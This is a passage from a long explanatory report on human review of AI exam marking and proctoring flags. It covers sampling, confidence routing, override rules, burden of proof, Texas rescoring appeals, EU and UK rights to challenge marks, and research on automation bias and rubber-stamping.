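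### What reviewers miss when they see only flags

California's reviewers could find that a flag was unjustified, but they could not learn from reviewing flags how many people had cheated without triggering one. This limit applies whenever people review only flagged sessions.

In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of 100,000 candidates copy-type, and a detector flags 800 of them along with 990 innocent people. Reviewers see these 1,790 sessions but not those of the 200 copy-typists the detector missed. If they judge every session correctly, they will confirm cheating in 45% of them. If candidates then learn to fool the detector and it catches only 400 copy-typists, the confirmed share falls to 29%. The reviewers cannot tell whether fewer people are cheating or more are escaping detection.

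Reviewers could also check some unflagged sessions for missed cheating, but they would have to check many to find a few cases. In the original example, only about one unflagged session in 490 involves copy-typing, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two cases on average. Reviewers might not recognise even those on video.

Exam bodies can also neglect this type of error when they have the data to measure it. Pearson's English test, PTE Academic, uses software to detect spoken and written answers that are mostly memorised. In *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), two human raters and the software independently judged 2,000 randomly selected essays. The raters agreed on 1,530, including 16 that only the software had flagged. Pearson's researchers re-examined those 16 and concluded that the software was right.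 The paper does not report how many memorised essays the software missed, although the same sample could have provided an estimate.

### When the machine is confidently wrong

Exam bodies often favour sending low-confidence answers to people. IELTS, which runs another major English test, notes that many experts recommend this. The approach does find difficult answers. For the short answers in Texas, the engine and human scorers agreed exactly about 15 percentage points less often in the low-confidence group than in the random sample. Two human scorers also agreed about six points less often, so many of these answers were harder for people too.

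However, most of the large disagreements on Texas essays were outside the low-confidence group. In the random sample, the engine's mark for ideas differed from the human mark by at least two points out of six in just under 10% of essays. The rate was about 17% in the low-confidence group, but that group was much smaller than the rest. A rough calculation from the Texas Education Agency's tables suggests that it contained less than 40% of the large disagreements. Well over 100,000 essays may have kept a machine mark for ideas that was at least two points away from the mark human scorers would have given. The human mark would not always have been better, since human scorers also disagree with each other.

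One reason is that a confidence value is a prediction. The Texas contractor fitted a statistical model to answers that people had already scored, to estimate from the engine's output when its score would match a human scorer's. If a new kind of answer produces the same pattern of output as a good essay, the model will assign it high confidence, however bad the answer is. Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI models do not necessarily reflect their accuracy.

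Memorised essays are a plausible example. Candidates learn a fluent text with gaps for the topic, and Hughes and Clesham acknowledge that the better ones can look relevant to the question. A scoring engine may detect nothing wrong with such an essay, and a human scorer who has never seen the template may also be fooled, so sending an answer to a person solves only part of the problem.

The percentile threshold sends roughly the least certain tenth of answers to people for each version of the engine, however accurate that version is. This keeps the workload predictable, but if the engine consistently scores one question badly, the threshold will not send many of those errors to people.

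### Cases near a pass mark

An exam body can also have people review answers or papers that the machine scores just above or below a pass mark. A one-mark error there can decide whether a candidate passes, but elsewhere it changes little. This method works well if the machine's errors are small.

Reviewing only the scores near the pass mark misses larger errors. The AI gave Ruth's candidate 11 out of 30 for an essay written as a dialogue, which deserved 19. If the pass mark were 18 and the board reviewed everything from 15 to 21, it would not review this essay, although the correct mark would turn a fail into a pass. The more severely the AI undermarks a good answer, the less likely its score is to fall within the band. The rule also depends on having only one boundary that matters. A school-leaving exam with several grades needs a band around each boundary, and together these bands may cover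 most of the candidates.

### What a random sample can find

Only random sampling gives every kind of error a chance of reaching a reviewer, including confident mistakes and missed cheating. How good a chance depends on the size of the sample and the number of errors. Suppose that an engine has made the same mistake on *k* answers and that each answer independently has a probability *s* of being in the sample. Any one of the wrong answers stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *s*, and all of them stay out with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore:

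1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Sample | 5 errors | 30 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 25% | 76% | 99.98% |

A review of a 10% sample will more often than not miss a fault that affects five candidates. There must be 29 errors for a 10% sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one, compared with 11 for a 25% sample.

In Texas, the 10% row, not the 25% row, applies to an ordinary-looking answer that the engine has scored wrongly and with high confidence. People there score more than a quarter of the answers, but only about 10% of answers are chosen at random. The other rules pick answers that the engine already treats as doubtful or odd.

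These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises the error. If reviewers notice it only half the time, a 10% sample is only as effective as a 5% sample, and the chance of catching at least one of five errors falls from 41% to 23%. Recognising a pattern is harder still, because the staff who monitor the results have to notice that several essays have something in common. Nearly a tenth of Texas essays show a gap of two points or more on ideas, so one more is unlikely to alarm anyone.

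Reviewing a sample of answers corrects only the errors in that sample. If a fault affects 30 answers, a 10% sample will on average contain three of them. Reviewers can correct those three, but the other 27 keep the wrong score unless someone works out what went wrong and searches for similar answers. Sampling is therefore useful mainly for detecting faults, and the exam body needs the time and authority to act on them before results go out.

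### Whether checking is worth the cost

This review takes up time that AI scoring was meant to save. Texas had about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2024), even though its redesigned tests contained six to seven times as many written questions as the old ones. Reform Austin's *TEA Replaces Human Exam Graders With AI* puts the expected saving at $15–20 million a year. Most of that would disappear if people had to read every answer as carefully as before. Williamson describes this dilemma for England and mentions three possible designs for an exam marked mainly by AI. People could mark every answer a second time, mark only a subset, or monitor the statistics.

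The first approach gives candidates the most protection. NCFE, the vocational awarding body, comes close to it by requiring assessors who use AI to review every submission in full, and acknowledges that this may reduce the time saved. Pearson has both people and a machine score the content of every response to two of its speaking tasks. If the human and machine scores differ at all, a senior rater decides.

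An exam board can have a person mark every script the machine scores and still save money, if it was already paying for two human readings. In Massachusetts, two people score every written answer in high school maths and science, whereas one person and a machine score each grade 10 English essay, with the machine serving as the second scorer. A board that pays for only one reading would save little or nothing, because it has no second scorer to replace.

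Texas uses human markers for only a subset of responses, which keeps most of the saving from automated scoring. However, the exam body decides which candidates get a human reader, and it has an incentive to choose cheap rules. A board with a fixed review budget should spend some of it on a random sample, rather than all of it on low-confidence or borderline cases. Without that sample, the board cannot estimate how many errors its other selection rules miss.

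Monitoring only statistics is the cheapest option and protects individual students the least. Averages can hide errors because generous and harsh marks cancel out. For the fifth-grade essays in the Texas random sample, human scorers gave an average of 1.73 points for ideas and the engine gave 1.75. The averages nearly matched, yet the two marks were at least two points apart on 11.6% of the essays. The agency knew about those differences only because people had scored the same essays. If Elena's essay had been one of them and the state had relied on averages, nobody would have read it unless someone requested a rescore.

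## The authority to override, at first review and on appeal

An override is a human decision that replaces, reverses or disregards an AI score or flag. An examiner's authority to make one depends on the limits the board sets and on what happens when someone disagrees with the AI's output. Exam bodies often describe this authority in a single phrase, such as "examiners can change any mark", but boards that use the same phrase can give their examiners very different powers.

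### What a reviewer may change

Override authority may cover only some outputs. In Texas, a human scorer's mark can replace the engine's, but only on essays that the state's routing rules or a rescore request sends to a person. A proctor may be allowed to dismiss a flag but not to decide the penalty if the flag stands.

A board can also restrict whether a score may be raised or lowered. On appeal, Texas lets a score rise or stay the same but not fall, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Pupils can therefore appeal without risking a lower score, but essays that the engine marked too high keep their marks.

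Limits on the size of an override can make the AI's worst mistakes harder to correct. A board that worries about erratic examiners might forbid them to move a mark by more than three points without permission. Most ordinary disagreements would fit within that limit, but Ruth, who thought an essay written as a dialogue deserved 19 instead of the AI's 11, would have to ask permission for her eight-point change.

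If reviewers need approval only when they change the AI's mark, a supervisor will see every override but none of the cases where the reviewer accepted the mark. The supervisor can then catch a reviewer's bad corrections, but not the machine errors that the reviewer let through. If a chief examiner can later restore the AI's mark without reading the essay and judging it for themselves, the reviewer's override is only a suggestion.

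Finally, reviewers who disagree with a mark can lose time, pay or standing. A reviewer who is paid a fixed fee per script and needs one minute to accept a mark but four to change it earns a quarter as much per minute when disagreeing. Requiring written reasons only for overrides has a similar effect. The risk to a reviewer's standing is harder to see. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 40%. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Examiners may reason in the same way, since they can blame the engine for a wrong mark only if they accepted its mark.

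### When the reader and the machine disagree

Suppose that the engine gives Elena's essay 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and that a human reader who has not seen this mark gives it 4. Suppose also that any further reader would give it 3. Her final score depends on the board's rule for settling the disagreement:

| Rule | What happens | Elena's score |
|---|---|---|
| The human score stands | The 4 replaces the 2 | 4 |
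| The two scores are averaged | The board takes the midpoint of 2 and 4 | 3 |
| A third reader decides if the gap is more than one point | The third reader gives 3 | 3 |
| A third reader decides if the gap is more than two points | Nobody reads the essay again, and a fallback rule applies | 3 or 4 |
| The machine only checks the human, and a second person reads if the gap is more than one point | The board averages the two human marks, 4 and 3 | 3.5 |

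Texas follows the first rule, which gives the reader full authority over every essay sent to a reader. The weakness is that nobody checks the reader. If the engine was right and the reader was tired, Elena gets two points she did not earn.

Averaging the reader's mark with the machine's gives the reader only half the authority over the final mark. To produce a final mark of *t* when the machine has given *m*, the reader must award 2*t* − *m*. The machine gave Elena 2, so for her to receive 4 the reader would have to award 6, which is above the scale's maximum of 5. The highest final mark she can get is 3.5. A reader who can see the machine's mark therefore has a reason to exaggerate their own.

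There is still a good statistical case for averaging the two marks. Let *M* be the machine's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the mark given and the mark deserved, and let *H* be the reader's. If the reader is right on average and the two make unrelated errors, the averaged mark has a mean squared error of (*M* + *H*)/4, which is smaller than *H* whenever *M* is less than three times *H*. Even a fairly poor machine can therefore improve the marks as a whole. But when the machine fails badly on one essay, which is when a board most needs a human, half of its error remains in the score.

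Whether an essay goes to a third reader depends on how large a gap between the first two scores the board allows. Elena gets another reading if the board acts on gaps of more than one point, but not if it acts only on gaps of more than two. Pearson's rule for two of its speaking tasks amounts to a threshold of zero, which is expensive, and most programmes would probably tolerate a small gap. A third-reader rule also depends on the human reader marking independently of the engine. If Elena's reader sees the engine's 2 first and settles for a cautious 3, the gap is only one point, and the essay doesn't go to a third reader.

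When a programme uses the machine only to check a human marker, the machine's mark never enters the score and can only cause another person to read the essay. This protects candidates if the machine misjudges unusual work, though it won't reveal an error that the machine and the marker share. It also requires a human to mark every essay.

### Who has to prove what

A reviewer can only uphold or dismiss a flag, so the board needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could require reviewers to uphold a flag unless they find evidence that disproves it, or to dismiss it unless they find evidence that corroborates it.

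In the earlier illustration, a detector flagged 800 people who were copy-typing and 990 who were not. Suppose the recordings contain independent evidence of cheating for 480 of the copy-typists and clear evidence of innocence for 300 of the others. The remaining 1,010 recordings are inconclusive.

| Rule | Copy-typists penalised | Innocent candidates penalised |
|---|---|---|
| The flag stands unless disproved | 800 | 690 |
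| The flag falls unless corroborated | 480 | 0 |

The reviewers, recordings and software are the same in both rows. Under the first rule, 46% of the people penalised are innocent, because a reviewer who finds no evidence either way has to uphold the flag. Only 320 of the 1,010 candidates with inconclusive recordings were copy-typing, so the board would be punishing people who were probably honest. Under the second rule, the reviewer can protect these candidates without proving anything, but the 320 copy-typists among them also escape a penalty.

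The burden of proof also determines who is harmed by careless review. If reviewers stop watching the recordings, all 1,790 flags stand under the first rule, which puts the burden on candidates, but are dismissed under the second. A board that chooses the first rule needs much better reviewers. It also asks candidates for evidence they rarely have. An innocent person accused of an odd typing rhythm can hardly reconstruct how they typed, while the exam body holds the recording and the keystroke data.

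A board might object that the second rule lets cheating go unpunished when it leaves no trace on video. This objection has some force if the detector produces few enough false flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the same 800 true flags would come with only about 10 false ones, and a flag alone would be strong evidence. But raising the threshold to achieve that rate would also make the detector miss more cheats, and the board would need to have measured the rate on its own candidates.

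The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how sure the reviewer must be. For the 2020 bar exam, California required "clear and convincing evidence" before its managers upheld a violation. In the illustration, a flag alone gives a 45% chance that the candidate was copy-typing, which would not meet even the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Corroboration should also be independent of the flag, because a second program that analyses the same keystrokes may repeat the first one's mistake. Proctors need guidelines on what other evidence counts as corroboration.

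Tan and Cheong, in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary*, describe a student at Adelphi University whose essay Turnitin labelled "100 per cent" AI-generated. Two other detectors classified it as entirely human-written. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the university's finding against the student and ordered its removal from the student's record, citing problems with the basis for the decision and with the appeal process. The case concerned an essay rather than a monitored exam, but a university that relied on a proctoring flag without corroboration might face similar objections.

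### Whether reviewers use the authority well

A board should want evidence that people who are free to override an algorithm correct its errors. Some of the best evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

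For some time after its launch in 2016, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed workers wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

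Agreeing with the recalculated score doesn't prove that the workers were right, because that score is also only a prediction. But the visits that followed support their decisions. Social workers who visited the families in that middle band opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made the difference, but they suggest several reasons. The workers heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave a score without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to consult the records. An exam board can give reviewers similar access to the evidence by providing the full answer or recording. Experience of deciding without the tool will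 be harder to preserve once new examiners have only ever marked with a machine's suggestion in front of them.

Workers also corrected only some of the errors. They still investigated more than half of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory, and they seem to have dealt with odd scores one at a time without discovering the fault that caused them.

Bail judges did much worse when they overrode an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges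 did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The skilled judges and the others overrode at similar rates and had similar experience, so an exam board could not identify its best reviewers by override rate or length of service. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A proctor who has just caught a blatant cheat might likewise treat the next few candidates more harshly.

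Overrides can also treat groups differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, in which departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, also covered in the review, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none.

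In child protection, by contrast, human oversight reduced disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared the decisions workers made with an algorithm's help to those the algorithm would have made alone. The extra investigations under the algorithm-only rule did not appear to prevent more harm to the children concerned, so the larger disparities may not have been justified.

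Unlike all these tasks, marking requires no prediction, because the essay is complete and a good examiner can judge it directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found people ignoring algorithms in forecasting tasks and following them too readily in diagnostic ones, where there is an answer to be found. Marking is more like diagnosis, so an exam board should probably worry more about examiners failing to override a wrong score than about reckless overrides.

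An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers supports that concern. Each teacher received a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) reports that when the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less fully and ended up 22% further from the right mark. When the mark was too generous, the label made no difference. If examiners elsewhere behave like this, the errors that survive review will mainly affect candidates whom the AI marked too harshly.

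### What Texas appeals reveal

An appeal is a later override with the same parts as an earlier one. In Texas, a parent or school district can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. The Texas Education Agency charges a fee, which it waives if the score changes. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) explains that high school results stay preliminary while districts submit these requests and become final in July.

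Dallas used this right to submit more than 4,600 answers for rescoring in 2024, and about 43% came back with a higher score. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% improved. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it, and one of them could stay in an athletics class instead of taking remedial English. Cave (2025) cites the Dallas figures in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, written for a Texas teachers' association, and describes the original scores as having "obvious flaws".

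Districts choose which tests to submit and naturally pick those whose scores seem too low, so 35% is not the engine's error rate. Statewide, nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 submitted tests (28%) had received higher scores by the end of July 2025. State officials emphasise that these are only 0.2% of the more than 3 million reading tests pupils took, but that isn't an error rate either, since nobody rescored most of the other tests.

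The ban on lower scores distorts the figure further. Suppose two equally good scorers agree on 60% of essays, and the second gives a higher score on 20% and a lower score on 20%. If the second scorer's mark counts only when it is higher, rescoring a random batch will raise 20% of the scores and lower none, making the first scorer look too harsh on one essay in five.

A state official told one district that the appeals had covered human-scored answers as well as machine-scored ones, and attributed the changes to the variability of judging writing. When the engine and a person disagree, someone still has to decide which was right. A Texas court made this point in July 2025 when it rejected a lawsuit by districts challenging the automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the machine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

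About 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Differences between readers would not normally produce so many large changes, even in a batch chosen because the scores looked low. One possible explanation is that many of these essays had received a zero, which can only go up. To find out, the state could have experts blindly rescore a random sample of third-grade essays, count changes in both directions, and compare the results for essays originally scored by the engine with those for essays originally scored by people.

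Some pupils can also appeal more easily than others. The Dallas Morning News reports a $50 fee, so Dallas would owe about $176,000 for the 65% of its 2025 requests that failed. A large district can spread that risk over thousands of tests. At the school where seven pupils moved up to a pass, most students come from low-income families, and the principal doubted that parents there would risk $50 on an appeal.

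Starting with the December 2025 tests, Texas automatically rescores the essay whenever a pupil's total is within one raw-score point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). These pupils no longer need a district willing to pay for a rescore. If a larger scoring error leaves a pupil further below that level, someone still has to request one.

The changes to school ratings in September 2026 came from the state's own review of very short answers that the scoring engine had not marked, not from either process. Texas Public Radio reports that scores rose on about 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. The state did not wait for complaints before reviewing these exams, so that percentage is a much better guide to how often its original rules denied credit than the Dallas percentages are to the engine's accuracy. It does not count undeserved credit,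 because the review could not lower a score.

### The right to an explanation

Candidates can challenge a mark more effectively if they know how it was decided. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes the exam uses described earlier. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

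Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a European exam board marked an essay under the averaging rule, it could not refuse to explain the mark just because a human had contributed half the score. A useful explanation would state that the engine gave 2, a reader gave 4 and the board averaged them, and would give the main reasons for the reader's mark. It would not need to trace the calculations inside a neural network, and it should not rely on the reasons that a language model prints beside its mark.

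Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new mark or a second reading. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it would not cover a system that falls outside the high-risk category under the exception for checks on human work. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it depends on a system being high-risk, so it is debatable whether candidates can rely on it before December 2027.

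### Academic judgement

Universities in England and Wales have a strong defence against students who dispute their marks. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns "academic judgment". The OIA defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student can complain that the university lost a page of an essay, but not that the essay deserved a better mark.

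Jim Dickinson, an editor at the higher education site Wonkhe, argues that AI marking could weaken this defence. The defence depends on an expert having read the work and formed an opinion. The OIA can examine whether that happened, because it can review questions of fact and the fairness of a process. A student who cannot argue that a mark of 58 should have been 65 might therefore still ask whether a person or an AI decided on the 58.

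Dickinson argues that when an academic checks an AI mark, the number on the screen becomes the default and disagreeing with it becomes work. Dickinson is answering the usual defence of AI marking, which is that an academic checks and signs off every mark. Universities save time only if the academic does not redo the thinking, and in that case the mark may no longer be the academic's judgement. A university could have to choose between saving time and relying on that defence.

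The argument is plausible but largely untested. A case summary published by the OIA in July 2025 describes a complaint from an MBA student who believed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the result of a detection tool. The dispute was about whether a human had done the work at all, so the case did not decide how much an academic must contribute when AI is officially part of the process.

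Hurried human marking raises much the same problem. An earlier Wonkhe article described workload models that allow 15 minutes to read a 2,000-word essay, grade it and write feedback. It gave the hypothetical example of a judge telling a university that it should have taken more care. If a rushed reading still counts as academic judgement, a university could argue that a brief review of an AI mark should count too. However, a reviewer can approve a mark without forming any opinion, whereas even a rushed marker has to decide on one.

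A university can reduce the risk by having the academic mark the work before seeing the AI's suggestion. The academic's opinion is then independent of the AI's, and the university can produce it if a student asks who decided. But the university would have to pay for a full human reading of every essay.

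## Why review turns into rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs almost regardless of whether they are right. Few reviewers intend to do this. Psychologists studying simulated flight described the main habits behind it long before exam boards had language models. A board can strengthen those habits through the caseload it sets and the mistakes it punishes.

Much of the early evidence for automation bias comes from *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which students flew a simulated mission while watching a set of gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.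 When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

Exam reviewers can accept a mark that the essay in front of them contradicts, or miss cheating because the software did not flag it.

### A mark already on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already on view and move too little away from it. Suppose that Ruth would have given the dialogue essay 19 if she had marked it alone, but she sees the AI's 11 first and settles on 15. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on how pathologists use AI to assess tissue samples, measures this pull as a proportion. If *b* is the unaided judgement, *a* is the AI's and *f* is the final one, the proportion is:

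|*f* − *b*| / (|*f* − *a*| + |*f* − *b*|)

Ruth's own mark was eight points from the AI's, and she moved four points toward it, so her result is 4/8, or 0.5. The result is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the AI's mark and 1 for one who adopts it. The calculation requires the reviewer's unaided mark, which most exam boards never collect when the AI's mark is on the screen from the start.

The most direct evidence from marking comes from an experiment with Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), where the error was unusually easy to find. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and could work out the right mark by counting. A pupil with four correct answers should have received 8 out of 10, and a pupil with one should have received 2, but the mark shown was always 5.

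When the right mark was 8, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away from it if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 of a point (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the source of their 22% figure. When the right mark was 2, teachers were nearly two points off on average under either label.

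The AI label therefore made a fairly small difference. Most of the remaining error occurred whichever label teachers saw. Anchoring on the mark of 5 could explain much of it, but every teacher saw a mark, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from other habits, such as giving credit for effort. It was also a survey about an imaginary pupil. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to compare teachers who have access to AI when marking a script with teachers who do not.

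The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. How much these groups differ from other teachers is uncertain, but the results give a board no reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

Real AI errors are usually harder to spot than a miscount. The University of Cambridge reported on a study of AI marking in which every system pulled marks towards the middle. Essays that human markers had given 75 out of 100 lost several points on average, and those they had given 50 gained several. A reviewer who sees 70 beside a first-class essay has no obvious reason to object, because 70 is a reasonable mark for a good essay.

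Some professionals do resist AI advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. In a classroom pilot, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that teachers did not treat the AI's output as final and stepped in when its comments did not match its grades. But a radiologist has the scan to study, and those teachers were using the tool to give feedback to their own pupils. A reviewer like Helen, with 48 seconds for each essay, has much less basis for disputing the AI's mark.

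### A long run of correct outputs

People also check less after a machine has been right for a while. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants whose system had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about 80% for those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

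Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. An examiner who has to check the AI's mark, write a comment and answer a supervisor's messages works under similar conditions.

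Checking less can also be a sensible response to an accurate AI. Suppose a proper check of an essay takes five minutes. If the AI is wrong on one essay in ten, a reviewer who catches every error will find one every 50 minutes on average. If the AI improves to one error in 100 essays, the same reviewer will need more than eight hours to find one. Each remaining error may still deprive a candidate of a university place, but the reviewer can now work a full day without finding one.

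Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar reduction in effort with current AI. People in their online fact-checking experiment worked less hard when the AI presented a confident prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Both can be true because a person can check a claim only briefly and still trust that check too much. For an exam board, the reduced effort is the greater worry because routing low-confidence marks to reviewers already misses the AI's confident mistakes. If such a mistake reaches a reviewer another way, a confidence figure beside the mark may discourage a close reading.

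Even a reviewer who checks an answer can become more convinced of it when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants' confidence in the answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. They were not experts in the subjects, so the result applies best to reviewers working outside their own field.

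Reviewers may not notice when their own checking gets worse. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with biased AI advice, participants who accepted more of the bad advice also tended to find the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). If an exam board asks its reviewers whether the system is working well, the most positive answers may therefore come from the reviewers who miss the most errors.

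### Errors too rare to expect

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

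Breast cancer specialists show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary work of a screening practice, where cancer is rare. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers, so lack of skill doesn't explain the extra misses at work.

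In marking, the rare target is usually a badly wrong mark. An examiner who has approved 200 reasonable marks will expect the next one to be reasonable, and may stop reading before the paragraph that shows it is wrong. Reading an essay differs from searching an image, so the percentages probably do not apply to marking, but the tendency to stop early plausibly does.

Proctoring reviewers tend to err toward whichever verdict is usually right. If nearly every flag is correct, they will tend to trust the software too much and uphold the few false flags. In 2020, however, California's reviewers upheld violations for only 1.5% of the candidates the software had flagged. Reviewers who see that many harmless recordings could fall into the habit of dismissing flags, which protects innocent candidates but lets more cheats through.

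### Too many flags for the working day

A reviewer who wants to check everything may not have time. Suppose a proctor has eight paid hours to review 400 flags, each with six minutes of video. Watching all the video would take 40 hours, so the proctor can watch only a fifth of it, an average of 72 seconds per flag.

| How the proctor uses the day | Flags watched in full | Flags never opened |
|---|---|---|
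| 72 seconds on every flag | 0 | 0 |
| Full video, no pauses or notes | 80 (20%) | 320 |
| Full video, plus one minute to record each decision | 68 (17%) | 332 |
| Full video at double speed, no notes | 160 (40%) | 240 |

In the first row, the records look best because the proctor has opened and decided every case. The decisions may also be the worst, since the evidence that clears a candidate could be in the four-fifths of the video that nobody watched. The board would need five proctors to watch everything, or more if they take breaks and write down reasons.

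If these flags are as accurate as those in the earlier copy-typing illustration, the 320 unopened cases in the second row involve about 177 innocent people and 143 copy-typists. The board will either penalise or clear them all, depending on where its rules place the burden of proof.

Proctors who are paid a fixed fee per flag, whether they uphold or dismiss it, earn less when they review carefully. A proctor who spends 72 seconds on each flag clears 50 an hour, while one who watches the full video each time clears 10 and earns a fifth as much. The evidence that such incentives damage exam review is indirect and comes from other settings, such as the Robodebt scheme.

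Giving reviewers more time would probably not be enough to prevent rubber-stamping. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology specialists with and without a time limit. AI help improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of assessments, wrong advice led a specialist to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make the specialists rely more on the bad advice.

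A figure like 7% understates how often wrong AI advice misleads examiners. *Stuck on Suggestions* divides the number of correct judgments abandoned after such advice by all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose an AI marks 1,000 essays and gets 100 wrong, and its mistakes lead examiners to abandon a correct mark on 40 of them. The reported rate would be 4%, but examiners would have abandoned the correct mark on 40% of the essays where the AI's mark needed correcting.

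### When nobody opens the flags

Some institutions that buy AI proctoring review few of the sessions it flags. ProctorU (2021), an American proctoring company, announced on 24 May 2021 that it would stop selling services that relied on AI alone. In those services, software recorded the session and flagged possible violations, and the school or test provider was supposed to review them. According to the company's data, institutions reviewed only about 11% of the flagged sessions. ProctorU planned to move these customers to review by trained proctors by the 2021/22 academic year.

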